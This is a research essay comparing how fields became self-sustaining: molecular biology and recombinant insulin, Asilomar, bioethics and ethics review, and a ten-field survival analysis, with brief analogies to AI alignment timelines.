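In 1933 the Rockefeller Foundation began paying scientists to apply the methods of physics and chemistry to living things. Warren Weaver, the mathematician who ran the programme, wrote in 1938 of "a relatively new field, which may be called molecular biology", according to Today in Science History's *Warren Weaver Quotes*. The Rockefeller Archive Center reports that government and industry were funding the field on a larger scale by the 1950s. The field kept growing after the foundation's programme ended in 1951, which is good evidence that it was self-sustaining by then, 18 years after the programme began.

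In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues found that genes are made of DNA. They mixed DNA from a deadly strain of pneumonia bacteria with a harmless strain. Some of the harmless bacteria became deadly, and so did their descendants. Many biologists had expected genes to be protein, and with this result they knew to study DNA instead.

James Watson and Francis Crick worked out DNA's structure in 1953, using Rosalind Franklin's X-ray evidence. DNA has two strands, each a sequence of the chemical letters A, T, C and G. A on one strand always pairs with T on the other, and C with G. Each strand therefore determines the other, which explained how a cell could copy a gene.

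Researchers next had to work out how a cell turns those letters into protein. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei made a strand of RNA, DNA's working copy, that contained only the letter U. They added it to an extract of bacteria and got a chain of a single amino acid, phenylalanine. Cells read the letters in threes, so there are 4³ = 64 possible "words", and by 1966 researchers knew what each one meant. Bacteria and people use the same code, so a bacterium could in principle make a protein from a human gene.

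In 1966 a chemist could have written out a gene for human insulin on paper, because Frederick Sanger had worked out the order of insulin's amino acids by 1955, but nobody could have built the gene or put it into a bacterium. In *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, Stern (1995) describes the tools of the time as inadequate for studying the genes of higher organisms.

### How to put a gene into a bacterium

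In 1970 Hamilton Smith and his colleagues described an enzyme that cuts DNA only at a particular sequence of bases. Bacteria use such enzymes, called restriction enzymes, to destroy the DNA of invading viruses. Researchers soon used another one, *Eco*RI, to move genes between organisms.

1. **Cut.** *Eco*RI finds the sequence GAATTC and cuts each strand after the G, leaving a loose tail of four letters, AATT, at each end. The researcher cuts both the foreign DNA and a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own.
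2. **Join.** The tails match, so the foreign piece sticks to the opened ring. A second enzyme, ligase, seals the joints.
3. **Copy.** The researcher mixes the rings with bacteria. The plasmid also carries a gene for resistance to an antibiotic, which then kills every bacterium that has not taken up a ring. A survivor that divides every 20 minutes has more than a billion descendants after ten hours, nearly all with the foreign gene.
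4. **Express.** If the gene sits behind a start signal that bacteria recognise, they copy it into RNA and build the protein.

In *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Yi (2025) recounts that Peter Lobban, a graduate student at Stanford, proposed most of this in November 1969, including using bacteria to make human hormones. In 1972 Janet Mertz, another Stanford student, and Ronald Davis discovered that the enzyme *Eco*RI leaves matching tails on the DNA it cuts, which made joining DNA much easier. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer used the method in March 1973 to join bacterial genes and copy them. By October they and John Morrow had copied frog DNA in bacteria, and the bacteria had made RNA from it.

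Making a human protein in bacteria was harder. Many human genes contain stretches that human cells remove from the RNA but bacteria cannot. Researchers could avoid these stretches by copying the finished RNA back into DNA, or by building the gene from chemicals. Har Gobind Khorana's team had needed nine years and 24 postdoctoral researchers to build one gene, but Keiichi Itakura, at the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles, reduced the work to weeks. Walter Gilbert and Allan Maxam at Harvard made reading DNA about ten times faster, so researchers could check what they had made.

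### Insulin from bacteria

Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech in April 1976 to sell products made this way. Genentech paid Itakura and his colleague Arthur Riggs to practise by making somatostatin, a simpler hormone than insulin. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had refused to fund the project because it saw too little practical use in the work. Bacteria made somatostatin in August 1977.

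Insulin consists of two chains with 51 amino acids in all, so its gene needs 153 letters plus start and stop signals. Genentech's team built a separate gene for each chain and put them into separate bacteria. Bacteria tend to break down small foreign proteins. *Strategies to Enhance Periplasmic Recombinant Protein Production Yields in Escherichia coli* describes how the team protected each chain by attaching it to a large bacterial protein. The team then freed the chains with a chemical that cuts proteins only at the amino acid methionine, which insulin lacks, so the chains stayed whole. The chains joined when exposed to air. Genentech announced the result on 6 September 1978.

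The drug company Eli Lilly developed the insulin into a product, Humulin. *100 Years since the Discovery of Insulin* dates the first human trial to July 1980, when 17 volunteers received it at Guy's Hospital in London. Lilly applied for US approval on 14 May 1982 and got it on 28 October, according to the FDA historian Suzanne White Junod (2007).

### Four starting dates

| Counting from | The interval measures | Years to Humulin (1982) | Years to reliable practice (about 1991) |
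|---|---|---|---|
| The field's name (1938) | how long a field takes from organised work to a product | 44 | 53 |
| Avery's experiment (1944) | how long a founding result takes to become useful | 38 | 47 |
| The double helix (1953) | how long a basic theory takes to become useful | 29 | 38 |
| Cohen and Boyer (1973) | how long a product takes once the main tool exists | 9 | 18 |

Weaver's programme began in 1933, so counting from the first deliberate work would add five years to the first row. The date for reliable practice is an estimate and covers only making human proteins in cells. A standard manual, *Molecular Cloning*, appeared in 1982, and in 1986 the FDA approved an interferon, an antiviral protein, from Genentech's rival Biogen. Allowing five years of results after that approval gives 1991.

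Molecular biologists shared a basic theory and model solutions by 1966 at the latest, 22 years after Avery's experiment. That is shorter than the 30 to 40 years Geoffrey Miller gave for reaching normal science. The 38 years from Avery's experiment to Humulin fall within Miller's range, but they run to a later end point than the one he used.

Which of these rows applies to alignment depends on whether researchers already have the tools they need. Biologists in the 1960s could not have answered that question about their own field. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found no evidence that anyone foresaw the new methods many years ahead, and David Baltimore, a leading molecular biologist, knew of no such prediction. Forecasting was difficult even after the tools arrived. As late as 1977, the president of Cetus, an older biotechnology company, thought genetically engineered insulin was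 at least five years away. Bacteria were making it the next year, although it took another four years to reach patients.

### Why nine years were enough

Insulin was an unusually easy first product. Doctors had prescribed it since the 1920s, so they knew what it did and how much to give. It came from the pancreases of slaughtered pigs and cattle, and NSF's *Biotech Pioneers* reports that in 1923 it took 10,000 pounds of pancreases to make one pound of pure insulin. Animal insulin also caused bad reactions in some patients. Lilly, the main American producer, therefore had customers waiting and a reason to invest.

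Interferon shows how much it helped insulin's developers to know their protein already. According to *How to produce 'marketable and profitable results for the company'*, researchers at the drug company Roche first purified human interferon in 1978 and still had to work out its amino acids. The FDA approved the first interferons in 1986, four years after the insulin drug Humulin, although the makers of interferon had the same methods for moving genes.

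Competition probably also saved some time. Gilbert's group at Harvard and a group at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) were also trying to make insulin. Both started from natural RNA, and Stern argues that they preferred this route because it could teach them how genes are regulated. Genentech only needed a product, so it could use an artificial gene, even though this taught biologists less.

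The FDA reviewed Humulin in five months, when its average was about 30 months. In Genetic Literacy Project's *Human insulin saga* (2022), the agency's medical reviewer explains that the FDA had long experience with insulin and with drugs from microorganisms, and saw no need for new rules. Junod reports that Lilly still had to file a full application, as for an entirely new drug. An average review would have delayed approval by only about two years, to late 1984.

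### Whether Asilomar delayed anything

In 1971 Mertz planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course she attended, feared that the bacteria might spread cancer. Mertz and her supervisor, Paul Berg, dropped the plan. In July 1974 Berg and other prominent biologists asked researchers everywhere to put off several kinds of gene-splicing experiment, mainly ones that would give bacteria genes from animal viruses or new resistance to antibiotics.

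The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with safety rules graded by risk. Cook-Deegan reports in *Do Research Moratoria Work?* that an NIH committee adopted the draft rules on an interim basis the day the meeting ended, and that nobody is known to have broken the moratorium. NIH published full guidelines in mid-1976.

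Mertz imposed the earliest delay herself. By June 1972 she had joined SV40 DNA to a plasmid that could have multiplied in bacteria, but she destroyed the combined DNA. Cohen and Boyer succeeded with safer DNA nine months later. The moratorium itself probably did little to delay insulin, because researchers were still improving the methods for reading and building DNA.

The guidelines caused more trouble. In early 1977 the UCSF group copied the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that NIH's committee had approved but its director had not yet certified. They destroyed the bacteria in March and, by their account, repeated the work in April with a certified plasmid, which Cook-Deegan describes as less safe than the first. For natural human genes, the guidelines required the kind of laboratory built for biological weapons research, so Gilbert's group spent a month at Porton Down, a military site in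 England. The Harvard Crimson's *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (1978) reports that they ended up with the rat insulin gene, apparently because rat DNA had contaminated the human genetic material they had isolated for the experiments. DNA Learning Center's *Cloning the human insulin gene, Walter Gilbert* attributes the trip to the moratorium, but that had ended more than three years earlier.

Genentech avoided these restrictions because they did not cover artificial genes. Riggs later said the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". Gilbert's group had bacteria making rat insulin by the summer of 1978, so without the guidelines it might have made human insulin a few months before Genentech did. The rules therefore delayed the drug by less than a year, if at all. They may have held back basic research on human genes more. Watson, who had signed the call for a moratorium, complained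 that the guidelines kept almost everyone in pure research from working with human DNA. NIH began to relax them in late 1978.

The organisms that biologists feared turned out to be very unlikely to arise. Grace, who studied Asilomar as a precedent for AI safety, points out that biologists were dealing with experiments they could already do, while much AI safety work concerns dangers expected 15 or more years ahead. Asilomar is good evidence that a small field with one dominant funder can stop some of its work for seven months without losing much. A pause long enough to complete a slow alignment agenda would have to last for years and bind competing companies.

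### Later techniques in the same field

If new techniques develop faster in a mature field, those that came after recombinant DNA should have taken less time to reach patients. The table shows the time from the first convincing demonstration of each technique to the first approval, in any country, of a medicine based on it.

| Technique | Demonstration | First approved medicine | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
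| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | Humulin, 1982 | 9 |
| Monoclonal antibodies | 1975 | Muromonab, 1986 | 11 |
| CRISPR editing | 2012 | Casgevy, 2023 | 11 |
| Gene therapy | by 1984 | Gendicine, 2003 | 19 |
| Antisense drugs, which block a gene's RNA | 1978 | Fomivirsen, 1998 | 20 |
| RNA interference, which makes cells destroy a gene's RNA | 1998 | Patisiran, 2018 | 20 |

The median is 15 years, which is probably too low for new techniques in general because the table leaves out those that never produced a medicine. All six intervals are shorter than the 38 years from Avery to Humulin, so starting within an established field does seem to help. But the intervals did not shrink as the field aged. CRISPR editing arrived 39 years after recombinant DNA and took two years longer to produce a medicine. With both techniques, it took seven years before the first person received the eventual product.

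The three fastest techniques also let their makers do the difficult step outside the body and test the result before a patient received it. Georges Köhler and César Milstein made monoclonal antibodies by fusing an antibody-producing mouse cell with a cancer cell. The hybrid multiplies indefinitely and makes one kind of antibody, which a company can purify like any other protein. Muromonab, the first such drug, prevented the rejection of transplanted kidneys, but patients' immune systems often attacked it because it came from mice. Antibody drugs came into wide use only in the late 1990s, after researchers used recombinant DNA to replace most of the mouse sequence with human sequence.

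CRISPR editing uses a bacterial enzyme, Cas9, which cuts DNA wherever the sequence matches a short guide RNA. To change the target, a researcher only has to order a new guide, whereas a restriction enzyme always cuts at the same sequence. Casgevy uses CRISPR to treat sickle cell disease, in which faulty haemoglobin deforms red blood cells. Doctors remove the patient's blood stem cells, and technicians use Cas9 to disable a switch that turns off a healthy fetal form of haemoglobin. Geneticists had identified the gene behind that switch by 2008, four years before the editing method existed, so this product too began with a known target.

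Developers of the three slower techniques had to get genetic material into cells inside the body, and for years they had no good way to do it. Patisiran's makers eventually enclosed their RNA in tiny fat particles, a method that mRNA vaccines also use. Once such carriers existed, new treatments could come much faster. In February 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare liver disease with a gene editor adapted to his mutation, about six months after they began work on it. Treating one patient did not require the large trials that a general product would, but the doctors also already had the editor, the carrier and a way to read his genes, so they mainly had to design and test a new guide for the editor. An alignment technique could develop as quickly if it needed only existing tools, but one that depends on a missing tool, such as a reliable way to read a model's goals, would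 have to wait for it.

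## Bioethics from research scandals to institutions

Philosophers, theologians and lawyers were drafting rules for experiments on people at the same time as biologists at Asilomar were drafting safety rules for gene splicing. Their field, bioethics, studies moral questions in medicine and biology, and produces principles, committees and courses. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) examined bioethics for the funder Open Philanthropy, partly because the field seemed to resemble early research on the risks of advanced AI. Bioethics spread through American medicine in about 20 years, but nobody has measured how well its main safeguard works.

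### From Nuremberg to Beecher

After the Second World War, an American court in Nuremberg tried 23 people, 20 of them physicians, over medical experiments on concentration camp prisoners. Several defendants argued that no law separated legal experiments from illegal ones. Leo Alexander, a doctor working with the prosecution, therefore drafted six requirements for legitimate research. The judges expanded them to ten in their verdict of August 1947, and the list became known as the Nuremberg Code.

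The code had little influence on researchers at first. According to *Evolution of informed consent in research*, no country has ever adopted it as law, and no major medical association has adopted it as guidelines. *The genesis of informed consent in the context of medical research ethics* points out that earlier guidelines, issued by Germany in 1931, had not prevented the Nazi experiments.

Henry Beecher, a professor of anaesthesia at Harvard, showed that respected American researchers were also mistreating their subjects. He published a scholarly article on research ethics in 1959, but few people noticed it. In 1965 he described 18 unethical studies to a meeting of journalists, and several major newspapers reported it. The American College of Surgeons (2022) recounts that two doctors, one of them a Harvard colleague, held a press conference the next day and accused him of "gross and irresponsible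 exaggeration". The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected a written version with 50 examples, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* published one with 22 in June 1966.

Beecher left out the researchers' names to protect them from prosecution. Maurice Pappworth, an English physician, did name researchers in a 1967 book on abuses in Britain and the United States. Harkness, Lederer and Wikler judge in *Laying ethical foundations for clinical research* that Beecher had more immediate influence, and contrast his standing in the medical elite with Pappworth's. They also note that Beecher disliked much of what followed. He doubted that subjects could ever give fully informed consent, and he trusted a conscientious researcher more than a review committee.

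### Tuskegee and the federal rules

Two new institutes soon gave people full-time work in the field. Daniel Callahan and Willard Gaylin founded the Hastings Center in 1969, and Georgetown University set up the Kennedy Institute of Ethics in 1971 with $1.35 million from the Kennedy Foundation. Within three years the Kennedy Institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students.

In 1972 an Associated Press article exposed a study that the US Public Health Service had been running since 1932 around Tuskegee, Alabama. Its researchers were following hundreds of Black men to see how untreated syphilis develops. They did not tell the infected men their diagnosis, and they kept withholding treatment after penicillin became standard in the 1940s.

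In 1974, Congress passed the National Research Act, which required any institution seeking a federal health grant for research on people to have an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews each study before it starts and can demand changes or reject it. The Public Health Service had begun requiring such committees in 1966 at the institutions it funded, but its own Tuskegee study continued until 1972.

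The act also created a commission, whose *Belmont Report* appeared in the Federal Register in 1979. The report pairs three principles with three practical requirements, and the Tuskegee study violated all of them.

- **Respect for persons** requires informed consent. The men did not know that they were research subjects.
- **Beneficence** requires researchers to weigh the risks against the benefits. The infected men went without a cure so that researchers could watch the disease progress.
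- **Justice** requires a fair choice of subjects. The researchers chose poor Black sharecroppers to study a disease that anyone can catch.

Tom Beauchamp of the Kennedy Institute was the report's main author. That same year, he and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook organised around similar principles. In June 1991, federal departments adopted the Common Rule, a shared set of regulations for research on people.

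### How fast schools and hospitals took it up

Muehlhauser takes his figures on teaching from *Before Bioethics* (2013), by the historian Robert Baker. In a 1972 survey of 102 American medical schools, none of the 94 that replied required a course in medical ethics, and 15 said they taught no ethics at all. By 1984, 84 percent of schools required a course in the first two years. A 2008 report found that all 59 schools in its data required ethics coursework.

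Baker also describes a rapid rise in hospital ethics committees, which advise on hard cases such as whether to withdraw life support. He puts the share of hospitals with one at 4.3 percent in a 1983 report and 60 percent in 1985. *Institutional Ethics Committees* (Heitman 1995) traces the two figures to different surveys.

| Survey | Hospitals covered | Share with a committee |
|---|---|---|
| Federal commission, 1982 | 400 with more than 200 beds | 4.3% |
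| Federal commission, 1982 | estimate for all US hospitals | about 1% |
| American Hospital Association, 1983 | those that responded | 26% |
| American Hospital Association, 1985 | those that responded | 60% |

The federal commission's survey was much stricter. *Hospital Ethics Committees* (Youngner, Jackson and colleagues, 1983) counted a committee only if it could take part in decisions about individual patients before they were made, and only 17 of the 25 hospitals that first reported having a committee met that test. The fairest measure of growth is therefore the rise within the hospital association's surveys, from 26 to 60 percent in two years, which is still very fast.

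Even 60 percent may be too high for the country as a whole, because hospitals with a committee had more reason to reply. Maryland passed a law in 1987 that required hospitals to have one. Two years later, 55 of the 63 Maryland hospitals surveyed had a committee, compared with 29 of 114 in neighbouring Virginia, which had no such law. From January 1992, accreditors required hospitals to have some mechanism for handling ethical issues. *Why Did Hospital Ethics Committees Emerge in the US?* (Aulisio, 2016) puts the share of hospitals with a committee at over 90 percent by the late 1990s.

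### Why it was quick

New machines forced doctors to make choices that medical knowledge could not settle. In the early 1960s, a Seattle hospital had 17 places for kidney dialysis and far more patients who would die without it. Belding Scribner, whose invention had made long-term dialysis possible, appointed a committee to choose among them. The God Committee, as critics called it, included a minister, a housewife and a banker, and it considered each candidate's income, marital status and "future potential".

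Baker argues that bioethicists came to answer such questions because organised medicine had stopped trying to answer them. From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association (AMA) left each doctor to interpret its ethical principles, so legislators and judges who wanted guidance turned to outsiders. European countries had the same technology, but their medical societies had kept their authority. The Dutch medical association negotiated the practice of euthanasia directly with legal authorities, and Britain's health service quietly limited dialysis to younger patients. American medical schools had not required ethics courses, so there was no market for textbooks. When the schools began requiring the courses, Beauchamp and Childress's book was available, and a generation of doctors learned ethics from it.

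Foundations helped pay for this. Muehlhauser estimates that bioethics received $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. He suspects the field would have grown much more slowly without the money, but says this is hard to know.

Other historians emphasise different causes. In *Strangers at the Bedside* (1991), David Rothman starts the story with Beecher, "a whistle-blower and a scandal". Tina Stevens treats bioethics as part of the wider criticism of science in the 1960s, and John Evans treats it as a struggle between factions for authority over medical ethics. Aulisio attributes the hospital committees to new technology and court cases, above all the case of Karen Quinlan, a young woman on a respirator. In 1976 her parents won the right to have it withdrawn. The New Jersey court wanted an ethics committee to confirm that she would not recover. According to Heitman, it wrongly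 assumed that hospitals commonly had one. New Jersey hospitals responded by setting up committees, and seven of the 17 in the 1982 survey were in that state.

Baker's account explains why bioethics arose in the United States better than it explains when. Britain also had dialysis machines and a whistle-blower, Pappworth, so these alone don't account for the difference. But the AMA had taken its hands-off position in 1903, and no rival profession took over for 60 years. The growth in hospital committees between 1983 and 1985 also had a more immediate cause. In 1983 the federal government issued the "Baby Doe" rules, which treated withholding care from severely disabled newborns as discrimination. Partly to keep the government out, organised medicine promoted the committees itself. Associations of hospitals and paediatricians proposed them as an alternative to federal investigators, and by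 the middle of the decade the AMA supported them too.

The Tuskegee scandal led to the 1974 law, but scandals do not always produce institutions. The Nazi experiments were far worse than the Tuskegee study, yet for years they led to little beyond a list of rules. By 1972, however, bioethicists were working full time on what the rules should be, and so many universities depended on federal grants that Congress could impose rules as a condition of funding. If a scandal leads governments to regulate AI in a hurry, they will probably adopt whatever methods alignment researchers have ready, even if they are untested.

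### Whether ethics review protects anyone

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) that the two agencies overseeing about 2,300 IRBs had never assessed how well the boards protect people. Official bodies had been urging the government to find ways of doing so since 1998. One of the agencies inspected fewer than 1 percent of its boards each year. In an earlier undercover test, GAO submitted a study of a fictitious medical device to three commercial boards, and one approved it. Since the 2023 report, the agencies have consulted experts on how to measure the boards' effectiveness but, according to GAO, have adopted no new measures.

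Academic research has not filled the gap. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls and colleagues, 2015) found that 53 percent of the studies it analysed looked at the committees' structures and protocols. *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?* (Coleman and Bouësseau, 2008) similarly criticises audits for mostly checking a committee's structure and procedures.

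It is hard to measure whether review prevents serious abuses, partly because they are rare. Suppose one study in 1,000 would seriously wrong its subjects without review, and review halves the rate. Researchers would have to compare about 47,000 reviewed studies with 47,000 unreviewed ones to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Only about 21,000 registered clinical studies were recruiting in the United States when GAO wrote its report, and nobody would let half of them skip review.

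The historian Zachary Schrag thinks that social scientists should not have to go through ethics review. *The case against ethics review in the social sciences* (Schrag, 2011) describes a committee that wanted written consent from every barista who served a researcher coffee while she chatted with the people she was studying. Another committee blocked interviews with failed suicide bombers, arguing that prisoners cannot consent freely. When a researcher sent an identical proposal to 18 committee chairs, their responses varied widely. In a survey of ethnographers, only 8 percent believed that the changes their committees proposed would protect the people they studied, and 32 percent thought the changes would harm those people. Schrag argues that the committees don't deserve credit for the good record of social science, because harm would be rare without them.

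This comparison is weaker for medicine, where Beecher and others documented abuses. Jeffrey Botkin, a federal adviser whom Schrag quotes, judged the system a success because he found no widespread, serious abuses under it. But doctors' training and public attitudes changed over the same decades, so the improvement might have happened with weaker committees or none.

Some defenders rely less on the record. Jennings argues in *Response to Schrag* (2012) that committees are justified because they improve researchers' conduct and reduce wrongs to participants. A researcher can wrong people without injuring them, for instance by deceiving them, so a count of injuries would miss some of the benefit. The Global Health Network's *Why conduct ethics review of social research* (2017) summarises a paper by Mark Sheehan, Michael Dunn and Kate Sahan, who argue that research is an institutionalised activity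 that forms part of human flourishing, so society should concern itself with how people do it. That is a reason to govern research, but it does not show that committees are a good way to do it. Another reply to Schrag, *Social science and ethics review* (2012), treats the problem as one of practice, not principle, but agrees with him that evidence of benefit is lacking.

Hospital ethics committees spread with equally little evidence that they worked. The committees that Youngner and colleagues found in 1982 reviewed about one case a year on average, though their chairs rated them highly. In 1990 Congress dropped a plan to require such committees because of concern that they were new and unproven, but accreditors went ahead with their own requirement. In 2006 Bernt, Clark and colleagues found that two decades of research had mostly described the committees rather than tested whether they worked.

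### Which milestone bioethics reached

Beecher's 1966 article is the best candidate for the founding result, because it helped shape the federal rules and because later historians treat it as a turning point. The table also shows times counted from the Nuremberg Code and from the first institute.

| Counting from | Shared principles (1979) | Required courses at most medical schools (1984) | Common Rule (1991) | Reliable practice (not reached by 2026) |
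|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuremberg Code (1947) | 32 | 37 | 44 | at least 79 |
| Beecher's article (1966) | 13 | 18 | 25 | at least 60 |
| Hastings Center (1969) | 10 | 15 | 22 | at least 57 |

Bioethics was probably a self-sustaining field by 1984, 18 years after Beecher's article. By then most medical schools had to teach ethics, so the field could have survived the loss of its founders and its largest foundation. It has not reached reliable practice, which makes it a censored case, like gene therapy and computer security. Thousands of committees follow written methods, but no published record shows how often those methods fail.

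Geoffrey Miller's figure of 30 to 40 years is too long for the social side of this history. Bioethicists shared an influential framework within 13 years of Beecher's article, though a framework for moral argument is easier to agree on than a scientific theory that experiments can refute.

Hospitals and universities adopted ethics committees because laws, grants and accreditors required them, but none required proof that the committees worked. In computer security, by contrast, researchers had methods that worked, but most companies did not use them. AI companies could set up safety boards and staff training as quickly as hospitals and universities set up committees, with as little evidence that they work. Alignment researchers can test their methods more easily than bioethicists can, because they can run the same model thousands of times with and without a safeguard and count the failures,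 at least for misbehaviour that shows up in tests.

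## Comparisons of many fields at once

Histories of single fields, such as cryptography and safety engineering, rely on different kinds of sources, so their dates are hard to compare. A researcher who studies many fields at once can apply the same rules to all of them, but has less time for each. In 2021 Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment, working with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a comparison of how academic fields that aim to build a technology become self-sustaining.

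### Ten fields, year by year

Snodin and Kinniment chose ten fields: AI, fusion power, solid-state batteries, quantum computing, genetic circuits, DNA nanotechnology, RNA vaccines, clean meat (grown from animal cells), atomically precise manufacturing (which would build objects atom by atom) and Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), a programme to repair the damage of ageing. They preferred large fields with a clear technical goal. They also studied reusable spaceflight but left it out because most of the work happened outside universities, according to *Overview*, their guide to the data.

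They usually spent 10 to 20 hours on each field, mostly reading Wikipedia, searching the web and skimming papers and books. For each year, generally from 1920 to 2020, they marked each of 29 factors as on or off. For example, "early prototypes exist" is on once someone has built a device that does at least part of what the finished technology would do. "Risk tolerant funding" is on when a field gets more than $1 million a year, in 1990 dollars, from funders who accept that the work may fail.

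They also estimated two dates for each field. The origin year is when someone first deliberately explored the technology, and the establishment year is when the field became self-sustaining. They expected a self-sustaining field to have steady funding from varied sources, many research groups applying for it, and agreement on the main problems. They thought quantum computing had not reached this point in 1993, when a few theorists relied on general physics funding. By 1996, two years after Shor's algorithm, the US government was asking for research proposals, and they judged the field self-sustaining.

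In *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, Snodin and Kinniment explain the date they chose for each of the eight fields that became self-sustaining.

| Field | Self-sustaining from | Main reason for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | 1955 | Several countries admitted to having reactor programmes |
| AI | 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop brought the researchers together |
| Solid-state batteries | 1992 | Researchers made the first fully solid lithium batteries |
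| Quantum computing | 1996 | The US government announced its interest |
| Genetic circuits | 2000 | *Nature* published the first two working circuits |
| DNA nanotechnology | 2001 | A US funding initiative began, and several groups were at work |
| RNA vaccines | 2005 | Researchers found how to avoid extreme inflammation |
| Clean meat | 2013 | A burger made from cultured cells had its public tasting |

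These fields took a median of 18 years from origin to establishment. The individual times were 5 years for genetic circuits, 63 for clean meat, and 16, 16, 17, 19, 26 and 26 for the others. Atomically precise manufacturing and SENS were still not self-sustaining when the study came out, 31 years after one began and 40 years after the other. Molecular biology and bioethics also took about 18 years to become self-sustaining, but the count for bioethics starts from a founding result, so the match is partly a coincidence.

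A field becomes self-sustaining long before it reaches reliable practice. Fusion research became self-sustaining in 1955 and still hasn't produced a commercial power plant. RNA vaccines reached the public in December 2020, 15 years after their field became self-sustaining. Molecular biologists could make human proteins dependably only about 40 years after theirs did. A field can also stop being self-sustaining. Snodin and Kinniment followed AI only until 1974, just before its funding collapsed, and Snodin accepts that one could argue AI was no longer self-sustaining at some point between 1960 and 2000.

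### Counting the unfinished fields

The median of 18 years leaves out the two unfinished fields, which makes the typical wait look too short. Treating them as finished after 31 and 40 years would also be wrong. Snodin therefore used the Kaplan-Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics designed for censored cases, those whose end has not been observed. It counts each unfinished field among those still waiting until its observed period ends, then drops it.

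Let *n* be the number of fields still waiting just before a given year and *d* the number that become self-sustaining in that year. The share not yet established falls by the factor 1 − *d*/*n*, so

*S*(*t*) = the product of (1 − *d*/*n*) over every such year up to *t*.

| Years since origin | Still waiting (*n*) | Established (*d*) | Share not yet established |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 × 9/10 = 0.9 |
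| 16 | 9 | 2 | 0.9 × 7/9 = 0.7 |
| 17 | 7 | 1 | 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.6 |
| 19 | 6 | 1 | 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5 |
| 26 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 × 3/5 = 0.3 |
| 63 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 × 0/1 = 0 |

Half the fields were self-sustaining after 19 years and 70 percent after 26, which left three that were not. Data for the two unfinished fields end at 31 and 40 years, leaving only clean meat. The curve therefore stays at 0.3 until year 63, when clean meat succeeds and the curve falls to zero. The implication that every field succeeds within 63 years depends entirely on clean meat.

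The average is even less reliable. It equals the area under the curve, about 31 years, of which 11 come from the long flat stretch before year 63. Snodin and Kinniment start clean meat around 1950, when they believe the Dutch researcher Willem van Eelen began working on it. Another historian might start from the 2005 plan for large-scale production, which would make clean meat an eight-year case. The curve would then level off at 0.2 instead of reaching zero, so it would have no average. The time by which half the fields were established would move only from 19 years to 17.

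Even the early part of the curve is uncertain because it describes only ten fields. If they were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share still waiting after 26 years would run from 7 to 65 percent. The method also assumes that the two unfinished fields had the same prospects as other fields of their age, which is doubtful if mainstream scientists had rejected their basic claims. Snodin warns against reading the numbers as forecasts for a typical field.

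### What came before success

In the 20 years before a field became self-sustaining, researchers usually got funding that tolerated failure, built early prototypes and formed networks. Often someone published a key paper, and people with resources usually came to want the technology. In five of the eight fields, manufacturing methods improved roughly 10 to 25 years before the field was established. Several fields became self-sustaining without a prestigious advocate, international competition or wide public awareness.

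Snodin also suggests that a field with fewer than 13 of the 29 factors is unlikely to become self-sustaining the following year, while one with more than 20 may well do so. He adds that a field that has had a high count for many years without succeeding is less likely to succeed than one would expect from its count.

Risk-tolerant funding alone was not enough for a field to mature. All eight successful fields had it before they became self-sustaining, sometimes for more than ten years, but the two unfinished fields had also had it for a decade or more. Both unfinished fields lacked a prototype and acceptance by mainstream scientists. A prototype may help a field by convincing funders and other researchers, or the lack of one may simply mean that the goal is very hard.

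### One judge for each field

Kinniment dated seven of the eight successful fields and Snodin dated the other, DNA nanotechnology. No two people dated the same field independently, so we don't know how often judges would agree. The same person also filled in a field's factors before choosing its establishment year, which *Overview* says needed "the most subjective judgement". A judge could easily have favoured a year when several factors had just appeared, which would make the factors look like better predictors than they are.

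Snodin found a possible sign of this bias. The factor count matched the establishment year suspiciously well when he compared the two in the same year, and less well when he moved the count a year either way. Bias may not be the cause, since an event like the discovery of Shor's algorithm can change several factors and a field's prospects almost at once. But he could not rule it out, so he avoided results that depended heavily on the exact year.

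He also tested how much the link between the factor count and establishment depended on particular fields and dates. He repeated the analysis with three randomly chosen fields missing, with fields drawn at random from the ten, and with random shifts in the establishment years that had a standard deviation of three years. The fitted curve moved each time but kept its general shape. These checks resolve the concern about random dating errors, but they cannot detect a bias that affected all the dates in the same way.

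Another check tested whether chance could explain the timing of the factors. An average factor had a 44 percent chance of first appearing between a field's origin and its establishment. Early prototypes first appeared in that period in all eight fields. If each of the 29 factors had a 44 percent chance, the probability that any of them would do so in all eight fields would be only about 4 percent.

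These judgements affect the waiting times less than they affect the factors. If every establishment year were three years too late, correcting them would lower the median wait only from 18 years to 15. Choosing different fields could change it far more.

### Stalled fields and what funders can do

Muehlhauser's case studies included bioethics and two fields that had barely grown, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Cryonics preserves people at low temperature in the hope that future doctors can revive them. It began in the 1960s, but companies had preserved only about 250 people by the mid-2010s. Eric Drexler and a small group of supporters had promoted molecular nanotechnology, also called atomically precise manufacturing, since the mid-1980s without attracting much money or scientific interest.

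Muehlhauser noticed the same pattern in both fields. Their advocates sought publicity before doing much technical work and were dismissive of the scientists whose help they needed most. Those scientists then kept them out. One cryonics supporter recounts that specialists in freezing living tissue threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so the cryonics groups had to build their own.

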